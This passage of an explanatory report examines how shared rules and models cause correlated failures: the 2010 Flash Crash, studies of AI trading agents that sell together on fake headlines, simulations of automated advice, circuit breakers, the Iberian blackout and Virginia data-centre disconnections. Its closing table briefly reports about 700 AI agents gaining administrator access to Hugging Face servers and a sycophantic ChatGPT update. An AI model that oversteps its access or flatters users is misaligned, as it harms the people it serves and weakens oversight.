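The selling rule was flawed because high volume doesn't mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then passed them back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total, although they typically hold no more than three or four thousand. If such trading lifts volume from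 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 2,700 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, even if no new buyer has arrived. The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44.

Then many automated buyers stopped trading. Their owners had programmed them to pause when prices moved unusually fast, since a sudden jump may mean that the data are wrong. The rule was sensible for a single firm, but as with the agents that guard a network, pausing was safe only while others kept running. So many firms had similar rules that buyers largely disappeared. A few shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled.

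Shortly after 2:45, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and prices began to rise. Most shares were back near their earlier levels by about three o'clock. The Dow Jones index had been down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, but closed only 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The speed of the recovery suggests that buyers were missing for a few minutes and that investors hadn't really changed their minds about what the companies were worth.

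### AI investors in a run on a fund

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied how AI investors might behave by putting them into a standard economic model of a run on a mutual fund.

Fifty investors each hold one share, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it now or stay invested. Anyone who redeems receives 1. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to give up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. If *W* investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

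payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how sound the fund's investments are.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 investors do, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. The best choice depends on what the others do. Redeeming is always better below θ = 0.5, and staying is always better above about 0.76. Between those values, theory allows either a full run or no run.

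Some of the agents used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. A Q-learning agent estimates each choice's payoff, usually picks the choice with the higher estimate, and then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Anand and colleagues trained 30 such agents together for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. In the basic game, the agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above that, which is a reasonable place to switch.

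The researchers then added the risk of default by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents now redeemed from much sounder funds than before. They switched from all redeeming to none redeeming only at around θ = 0.85, well above the level at which staying is better whatever the others do.

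For example, at θ = 0.8, if everyone stays, staying pays 2 in 80% of rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1.6, compared with a certain 1 from redeeming. Each default lowers the agent's estimate of this average by a tenth, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94. From then on the agent redeems, and it no longer sees the good payoffs that would correct its estimate. A streak of five comes up about once in 4,000 rounds, but fewer defaults are enough if the estimate is already low.

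The agents sometimes tried the other choice at random, but less often as training went on. Researchers call avoiding a choice after a bad result the "hot stove effect", from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Each agent that left also reduced the payoff for those that stayed. When defaulting funds paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 20 percentage points. Slower learning delayed the runs but did not prevent them.

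The other agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528, each acting as an investor, with the same instructions and randomness set to zero. These agents calculated average payoffs correctly, so the risk of default made almost no difference to them. They never ran on a fund when staying was clearly better. Between the two thresholds, however, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some expected the rest to stay, some expected a run, and some treated the two as equally likely.

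Anand and colleagues see this unpredictability as a risk in its own right. For correlated failure it is mildly reassuring, since identical copies of a model did not always make the same choice. But the copies disagreed only where the problem has no single right answer, and when one choice was clearly better they all made it. Fewer agents redeemed when the instructions didn't mention funds or investors, so a provider that rewrites its standing instructions could shift the behaviour of a whole group.

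In another version, each agent received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All the agents now reasoned the same way, redeeming if their estimate fell below a cutoff. At θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Agents that share a rule may not all act at once if they have different information.

The experiment is a limited guide to real trading because it used one language model from 2025, ran each case three times and gave the agents the exact formula for their payoffs. Q-learning is also much simpler than what trading firms probably use. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues' *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short article about the same work, attributes 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. That seems high for machine learning alone, since figures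 of this size usually cover all automated trading.

### Language models that read the same headline

Language models acted much more alike when the signal was clear. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position in a share, then showed them fake bad news. All three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown the text of a false press release from 2000, which had cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Investors fell for that hoax too, but with language models, more traders may make the same mistake within the same few seconds.

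Wang and Saxena put hundreds of agents that decided like these models into a simulated market. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Wang and Saxena also tested a market with no false news where a fall the size of the Flash Crash was already under way. With 400 added agents whose model sells when prices drop, the fall was 17.3% instead of 9.2%.

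The figure of 400 doesn't carry over to real exchanges, because it depends on how large the agents' positions are compared with the simulated market. The experiment is more useful as a test of safeguards. An automatic order freeze that didn't wait for a language model to respond, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, removed both effects. Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 published trading-agent designs. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven with released code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are academic designs, though, and commercial brokers usually add their own checks.

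### Kohli's simulation of automated advice

The largest of these simulations, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), gave each ordinary saver an AI agent that formed a view of 20 large American shares, adjusted the saver's portfolio, checked its risk and traded. Prices combined real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 with the effect of the agents' own orders. The agents followed simple rules and were not language models, but Kohli set the correlation between their views to match measurements of real models.

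The average correlation between two agents' views is

average correlation = (1 − *h*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]

Here *H* is the chance that two agents use the same provider, ρ is the share of the models' views common to all providers, and *h* is the share of an agent's view specific to its client. Kohli took *H* = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market, and ρ = 0.48 from an earlier experiment. With *h* = 0.4, the average correlation is 0.49. The formula for the effective number of independent agents then gives about two independent investors, even with millions of clients.

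Spreading the clients over a great many providers would raise this only to 3.5, because the models share so much. But Kohli gives no source for the value of *h*, and the effective number would be 1.5 if *h* were 0.2 and 12 if it were 0.9. Chatbot usage is also a rough guide to which models manage people's savings. Using shares of business spending on models instead raises the result to 2.7.

In the simulation, the similarity of views had little effect on the market as a whole. Kohli's main measure is "tail liquidation". This is the five-day fall in the share index, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded in only one period in a hundred. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It did not rise when fewer providers served the agents, and if anything it fell slightly.

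An agent's view mostly determines which shares it holds. An agent with a negative view of one company sells that company's shares and buys another's, so shared views cause crowding in particular shares but little selling of the whole market. The automated risk rules caused the market-wide selling.

Half of Kohli's agents limited the volatility of their portfolios, with a target that corresponds to market volatility of roughly 20% a year. If volatility rises from 20% to 40%, each of these agents must cut its holdings by about half. Under another rule, 30% of the agents halved a client's holdings after a 15% loss. The agents all calculated volatility with the same formula and traded immediately, so they sold on the same days whichever company's model they used. Tail liquidation was roughly a third to a half lower with a traditional automated adviser that reviews each client once a month, on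 staggered dates.

Kohli compares this to portfolio insurance, which investors blamed in part for the crash of October 1987. Institutions then managed $60 billion to $90 billion using formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. If every 1% fall leads to selling that lowers prices by another κ (kappa) per cent, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), the same formula as for misbehaviour spreading on the message board.

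κ stayed small in Kohli's model, reaching only 0.06 even in a harsher version in which every agent followed the risk rules. A κ of 0.06 makes a fall about 6% larger. Nearly all the selling was therefore a synchronised response to a volatile market, with very little cascading from one agent's sales to another's.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the crash of early 2020, the simulated agents deepened the fall in these shares from 39.7% to about 48%. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final fall slightly smaller. The agents barely changed overall market volatility, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have had no warning.

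### Dispersed rules, slower trades and a cap

Because the risk rules caused the selling, Kohli tried changing them, as well as changing the mix of models:

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's shares | no change (±5 points) |
| Much more personalised advice | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
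| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on agents' total trading in busy periods | −35% (±4) |
| Last three changes together | −63% (±4) |

The most effective single change was to vary the settings, so that one client's agent starts selling at a lower level of volatility than another's. Every client still has a limit, but the limits no longer take effect on the same day. The three successful changes partly overlap, so together they achieved a smaller cut than the 76% expected if each had removed its usual percentage of whatever the others left.

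The other two changes also made the cap restrict trading less often, on 0.7% of days compared with 14.6% when it was used alone. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients. In the 2020 replay, the three changes reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, although the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero.

The best remedy depended on which selling rule the agents followed. Varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65% when all the agents had volatility targets, but had no clear effect when they all followed a rule to sell after a loss. Slower trading worked better for that rule. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite, because it left out the volatility that every agent sees regardless of its own trades.

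These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who used Claude to help write the simulation and the paper. The model represents other investors only through a formula for how orders move prices. In a real market, bargain hunters might soften a fall by buying, and traders who saw it coming might make it worse by selling first. The model also covers only large American shares, which are among the easiest assets to sell. The size of the effects is uncertain too. The paper gives tail liquidation as both 1.41% and 1.95% for what seems to be the same baseline, probably because the random draws differed. Comparisons between runs with the same draws, like those in the table, are more reliable.

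### Whether it helps to have more providers

Kohli's finding on providers conflicts with the advice in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They prove that in their mathematical model, a fleet of agents built on one foundation model keeps a minimum level of extreme risk however large the fleet grows. Monitoring can't remove that risk, so they recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave it to others to fit the mathematical model to real data.

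Kohli and the two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee, are largely concerned with different dangers. Nagaraj and Lee focus on a fault in the shared model itself, and another of Kohli's experiments supports their concern. Kohli gave agents a false, pessimistic signal for five days. When it reached only the dominant provider's agents, who were 80% of the total, share prices fell by up to 1.05%. When it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers, prices fell by 0.19%. When it reached every provider's agents, prices fell by a little over 1.2%, whether the market had a dominant provider or ten equal ones. Having more providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, but not from false information that reaches all of them.

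The design of the simulation also partly explains the result for ordinary conditions. Kohli placed the risk rules outside the models and made them the same for every provider's agents, so changing providers could hardly have made the rules less alike. The choice of model might matter more in a system where the language model itself decides when to sell everything. But Wang and Saxena's three models, each from a different company, all made the same decision, so using several suppliers might still not have helped.

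Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection after the fact can't substitute for prevention if the harm is irreversible and nobody can intercept the action in time. Share trading is less exposed to this problem than many other activities because exchanges can cancel some trades, as they did with the worst ones in 2010. But they can't cancel every sale at a low price, so someone whose agent sold near the bottom of a real crash would normally have to accept the loss.

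### What circuit breakers can stop

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically after a large price move, which gives people time to check the news and buyers time to return. Since the Flash Crash, American regulators have added limits for individual shares and tightened the breaker for the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened each time.

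The trading pause for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down, never started in the 300 runs of Wang and Saxena's simulation that included a fake headline. The rule sets a band around a share's recent average price and stops trading only if the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. In the simulation all the orders arrived almost at once, so the selling may have ended before the pause could begin.

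Breakers can also add to the selling if traders rush to get out before trading halts. China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of January 2016. It closed the market early twice in four days, and regulators suspended it that week. AI agents might also rush to sell if they could see a limit approaching. A pause also helps less if every agent rereads the same false headline during it and still tries to sell when trading resumes.

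Wang and Saxena found that hard loss limits outside the model prevented crashes, whereas in Kohli's simulation automatic cuts after a loss helped cause the selling. The findings may differ because a limit that blocks further orders reduces selling, while one that forces a sale adds to it, especially if thousands of clients have the same threshold. Kohli's results suggest that a platform that needs forced sales should at least carry them out slowly.

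### What supervisors know about agents

Supervisors have worried about shared models for some years. Kohli cites reports by the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, that name herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten stability. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an assessment by European Central Bank staff of AI's benefits and risks for the financial system. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that in June Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

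Much less is known about how many agents actually trade. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of reported uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. That survey is now old, and agents have since become available to the public. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. In a March survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% said they used them to help with portfolio decisions.

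The Robinhood figure allows a rough check on Kohli's assumptions. Even if each of those accounts held $100,000, which is probably far too high, together they would hold $15 billion, or about 0.025% of an American share market worth more than $60 trillion. Kohli's baseline of 5% would be $3 trillion, 200 times as much. Other brokers' customers use agents too, and professional firms may run many more, but retail agents would have to manage far more money before they could sell on the scale Kohli simulated.

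Even less is known about payments. Visa, Mastercard and Google all introduced ways for agents to pay on a customer's behalf in 2025, but supervisors don't appear to have published a count of these payments. This matters because payments, unlike share trading, are an essential service. Anand and colleagues note that the logic of their game also applies to bank runs, which could interrupt payments more directly than a run on a mutual fund.

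Many existing rules apply to agents because they cover automated trading of any kind. In the European Union, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its orders at once, set limits on orders before they reach the market, and test its systems with twice the largest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. In the United States, brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be errors. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, told firms in 2024 that their duties to retail clients still apply when they use AI.

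These rules would catch an agent that sends absurd orders but would do little about the selling in Kohli's simulation, where every order was reasonable for the client and within the limits. Some firms also lack basic controls. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked a way to shut off an AI model or a procedure for reporting its failures. However, Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, and the survey concerned AI models in general.

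To anticipate synchronised selling, a supervisor would need figures from many platforms at once. Kohli tested several possible warning signs in 240 simulated markets with widely varying features. Provider concentration did not help predict tail liquidation. A better predictor was an index based on how much the agents' combined trading varied from day to day, adjusted for market volatility and the effect of orders on prices. It explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation across markets held back for testing. Platforms could supply the totals without revealing any client's trades, but someone would have to require them to do so.

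Stress tests could answer part of the same question. In November 2024 the Bank of England published the results of one in which it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock, then examined the combined effect of those responses. Firms have more difficulty describing what they would do when a language model makes the decision, because its answer can change with the wording of its instructions. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI.

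## Power grids and automatic responses that act together

Unlike a stock exchange, which can stop trading while people check the news, a power grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If the two differ too much, automatic equipment starts disconnecting power stations or customers within seconds. Electricity is also an essential service, so a grid failure can come much closer to a catastrophe than a market crash can.

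### How a grid cascade works

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying immediately shifts to neighbouring lines. If four parallel lines each run at 70% of their limit and one fails, the load on the other three rises to 93%, which they can carry. If a second line fails, the load on the last two rises to 140%. Protective relays, which measure current and voltage and open a switch when either leaves its set range, then disconnect those two lines as well. This protects the lines from damage but shifts their load to other lines.

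Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one large line or power station. This works well if failures are independent, because operators usually have time to adjust before the next one, but less well if one cause removes several parts at once.

Frequency and voltage show whether a grid is in trouble. Frequency, normally 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when generation is short and rises when demand suddenly drops. Voltage varies from place to place and depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain electric and magnetic fields but delivers no net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows through them.

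### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts published the final report in March 2026. More than 50 million people were affected, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of that report. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain.

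In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
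| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and led more plants to disconnect. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in 78 seconds. That was equal to only about 8% of the 31.5 GW of demand that Spain and Portugal then lost, based on figures from Digital Substation.

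Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. Its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, when cutting off customers helps. But doing so also reduces the flow of power through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain also had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. According to ENTSO-E's press briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations had lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them.

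The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less, whatever the voltage. Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected. Several conventional power stations absorbed too little reactive power, and in some cases their settings seemed to follow the manufacturer's defaults. The blackout was therefore a synchronised response that turned into a cascade, because many devices followed their own rules as the voltage rose and their combined reaction raised it further.

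The blackout led to a dispute over Spain's reliance on renewable energy (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). The panel's findings suggest that how plants controlled voltage mattered more than renewable energy itself. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more of the heavy spinning machinery found in conventional power stations would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with the rest of Europe's.

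To restart a grid, operators first use power stations that can start without outside electricity. Several attempts to do this failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Electricity from France and Morocco also helped. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. The blackout affected enough people to qualify as a catastrophe but didn't last nearly long enough. If the neighbouring grids had failed too, or the high voltage had destroyed many transformers, recovery would probably have taken much longer.

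### Data centres that disconnected together in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line there, according to an *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to put the line back into service, which led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second, and relays cleared every one correctly.

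Data centres nevertheless cut their demand by about 1,500 MW, as much as one or two large power stations produce. When the voltage dips, their batteries take over instantly, and many systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically switch the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

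This synchronised response involved no AI decisions. Trying to reconnect a line is sensible because many faults are brief, and leaving an unstable grid is sensible for a data centre that needs uninterrupted power. The harm came from the two responses combining, and from so many sites having the same rule. An engineer writing in Power Magazine attributes the "correlated tripping" to companies copying the same designs from campus to campus.

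The grid handled the 2024 event easily. Frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles per second, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. But planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, not the loss of so many customers at once. Later events have been larger.

On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand disconnected from the same area's grid. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the apparent cause as a set of badly tightened bolts, which let a fitting overheat until a wire pulled free. The loss of the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) This event is more worrying than the one in 2024 because the second disconnection was the beginning of a cascade.

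The cascade stopped there. The regional grid operator, PJM, reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the rules allow. The data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reports that Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of its operating committee, thought the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early.

Regulators are trying to make data centres less sensitive to voltage dips. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert about large computing loads, because losses of these loads happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that the alert's actions are not mandatory. The federal energy regulator has since ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards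 by the end of 2026, but rules on which dips a data centre must tolerate aren't expected until 2027. In November PJM proposed its own rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

A common minimum should make mass disconnections rarer. But if every site sets its equipment exactly at the minimum, a slightly worse disturbance could still disconnect them all. Varying the settings above the minimum might help, as variation reduced simultaneous selling in Kohli's simulation.

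### Two networks that need each other

During the Iberian blackout, phone systems failed at some power stations and local grid companies, which slowed the restart. Restoring electricity requires communications, which themselves need electricity. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), published in *Nature* in 2010.

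The model has two networks, A and B, which could represent power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in A has a partner in B, and neither works without the other. A node must also belong to the largest connected cluster in its own network. A failure then spreads as follows:

1. A random share of the nodes in A fail.
2. Other nodes in A fail because they have lost their connection to A's main cluster.
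3. The partners of all these nodes fail in B.
4. This breaks up B, so more of its nodes lose their connection to the main cluster and fail.
5. Their partners in A fail, and the process repeats from step 2 until no more nodes fail.

The outcome is easy to calculate for large networks with random links. Let *a* be the share of nodes in A that survive the first failure, *d* the average number of links per node, and *s* the share still working at the end. For a single network,

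*s* = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*ds*))

Here *e*^(−*ds*) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the main cluster. With two dependent networks, a node and its partner must each have a link to their own main cluster, so the term in brackets appears twice:

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*ds*))²

With an average of four links per node, the two equations give:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
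|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

The working part of a single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes have failed, whereas in two networks that depend on each other, the working share drops abruptly from 31% to zero once the initial failure reaches 38.6%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between the two cases.

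The collapse can also seem about to stop. If 40% of nodes fail at first, the main cluster shrinks to 53% of A, then 43% of B, then 39% of A. By the seventh round, it is losing only about 1.5 percentage points per round. The losses then accelerate, and the last 22% disappears in three rounds.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected nodes makes a single network more robust against random failures but makes networks that depend on each other more vulnerable to them. A highly connected node in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and fail when that node fails.

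The model leaves out the reserves and operators that real grids have. A mobile phone mast with a battery doesn't fail the moment its local power station does, and a grid operator can start another power station. *The October Tell*, a blog post by kilovar1959 about a week of tight supply on PJM's grid in October 2026, lists the steps that PJM can take before it has to cut off customers, including calling back power stations from maintenance and paying large customers to use less. PJM had permission to use data centres' backup generators as a last resort that week, but never needed them.

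But reserves help only if they are of the right kind and act in time. Spain had unused shunt reactors and still lost its whole grid. The model can also overestimate how much of a grid survives. In the version with four links per node, about 86% of both networks survive when 8% of nodes fail, whereas Iberia's whole grid collapsed after losing generation equal to about 8% of demand. The comparison is loose because nodes aren't megawatts, but it shows how much depends on voltage, which the model leaves out. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can make a collapse abrupt, but it can't predict how large a failure a real grid would survive.

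### Where industrial control uses AI

There is no well-documented case in 2026 of a language-model agent that opens switches on a power grid or runs a water plant without human approval. Companies don't always disclose how they run such systems, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this never happens. But it is consistent with McKinsey's survey, in which firms were much more likely to be scaling agents in office and software work than in manufacturing.

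AI is more established in forecasting and maintenance. Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and industrial companies use it to spot equipment that may soon break. Language models mainly help people search and summarise documents. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a trial of software that uses generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages.

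Some AI systems control machinery directly, but they are narrower than language-model agents. Google has used machine learning to run cooling equipment in some of its data centres since 2018, within limits its engineers set. In 2022 a similar system controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days.

The blogger kilovar1959 (2026) wrote in *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days* that people still made the main decisions during PJM's heat emergency in July 2026, remarking, "No AI in control here." This comment is not an official finding, but it fits PJM's account of how its staff handled the data-centre event later that month.

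The main official guidance is US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, issued in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a particular job, test and govern it, and keep people able to oversee it.

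CISA gives two examples of what can go wrong: a model of an industrial process may drift, becoming less accurate as the process changes, and AI may bypass a safety procedure. Drift would often differ from plant to plant, so it would not necessarily cause many failures at once, but an update from a shared supplier could. The newer American measures on computing loads cover the electricity that AI consumes, not AI that controls equipment.

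### How agents could become part of a cascade

Today's language models would have been too slow to affect the Iberian cascade much once it had begun. The ordinary lines to France were lost only 24 seconds after the transformer near Granada, so an agent that needed ten seconds for each decision could have made two decisions in that time. Agents are therefore more likely to help create the conditions for a cascade or to interfere with the recovery.

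Agents could contribute to correlated failures through equipment settings. Engineers could reasonably ask agents to draft protection settings for hundreds of solar plants or data centres. If the agents all copied the same unsuitable default, nothing might go wrong until a disturbance affected every site at once, much as CrowdStrike's missing 21st value did no harm for months. Even without AI, some of the power stations in Spain appeared to use default settings. Agents would add to the risk if they made settings more uniform or led engineers to give them less attention.

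Shared forecasts could also leave several grids short of power together. If ten regional operators' demand forecasts each have an error with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and the errors are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3,200 MW. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 7,400 MW, so neighbours who expect to share reserves may all need them on the same day. Any widely used forecasting program could introduce a shared bias, whether or not it uses a language model.

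Agents without access to a grid's controls could still affect it by deciding when to use electricity. If agents told a million electric cars to start charging at the same moment because the price had dropped, and each drew 7 kW, demand would jump by 7,000 MW. That is nearly twice the size of the drop in Virginia in 2026. Market signals can already have such effects. According to Power Magazine's account of the Iberian blackout, schedule changes drove rapid changes in generation, which moved the voltage.

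Data centres also link AI to the grid. A grid fault can make them disconnect at the same time, and if their backup power fails, the agents they host stop too. Switching to another AI provider would then help only if that provider's data centres still had power. If grid operators came to rely on those agents to manage a restart, each system would depend on the other, as in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues. The documented uses of AI in control rooms give little reason to think that grids currently depend on AI in this way.

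### Protections that work without agents

Many protections act on physical measurements and don't need a language model. A relay disconnects a faulty line when the current is too high, regardless of an agent's assessment. In the 2026 event in Virginia, relays cleared each fault within two to three cycles, or at most a twentieth of a second. Water and chemical plants use hard-wired switches that stop a machine before it damages itself, and pressure-relief valves that open mechanically when the pressure gets too high, even if an agent has sent the plant a dangerous command.

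These devices mainly protect equipment, though, and may do so by cutting off service. In Spain they disconnected generators as the voltage rose, which contributed to the blackout but limited damage to machines that operators would need afterwards. A failure would generally last weeks only if it destroyed equipment that is hard to replace or kept operators from restarting what survived. Digital relays run on software, so they are independent of an agent only if the agent can't change their settings.

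Manual operation is the last safeguard, and it takes preparation. The Iberian panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training for operators at least every three years. Without such practice, staff who usually rely on automation may not be able to take over quickly, even if manual controls are still in place. The panel also recommended that grid operators and important power stations have voice communications that work for at least 24 hours without public networks.

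## Whether these failures could cascade into a catastrophe

The Iberian blackout cut off power to enough people that it would have been a catastrophe if it had lasted weeks instead of hours. Failures of AI agents and models have been much further from catastrophic. To judge whether a far worse failure is plausible, it helps to compare what the systems in each case shared, what they controlled and how the failure ended.

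| Case | Shared element | Trigger | What failed | Authority | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | similar rules for pausing | one large automated sale | many firms' trading programs | buying and selling shares | about half an hour | automatic trading halt, then buyers returned |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | security software | faulty file sent to all customers | 8.5 million computers | could crash the whole computer | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about ten days for nearly all repairs | technicians deleted the file |
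| ChatGPT's sycophancy, 2025 | one model | update | a service with 500 million weekly users | advice only | about four days | OpenAI restored the old model |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | one grid, similar voltage rules | rising voltage | power for over 50 million people | electricity supply | up to 16 hours | restart with help from neighbouring grids |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | software package | malicious version | unknown number of computers, 119,000 downloads | access to passwords and tokens | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI blocked the package |
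| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | model, goal and message board | one agent's discovery | about 700 agents | administrator access to servers | about two days | many stopped for unknown reasons, Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Virginia data centres, July 2026 | similar backup-power rules | fallen wire | 3,800 MW of demand | their own use of electricity | under half an hour | PJM cut generation, sites reconnected |
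| AI outage, September 2026 | probably a data centre, for two of the three services | outage in Memphis, apparently separate routing error at OpenAI | Claude, Grok and ChatGPT | tasks that customers had delegated | 3 hours 44 minutes, with all three affected for at least 34 minutes | engineers restored service |

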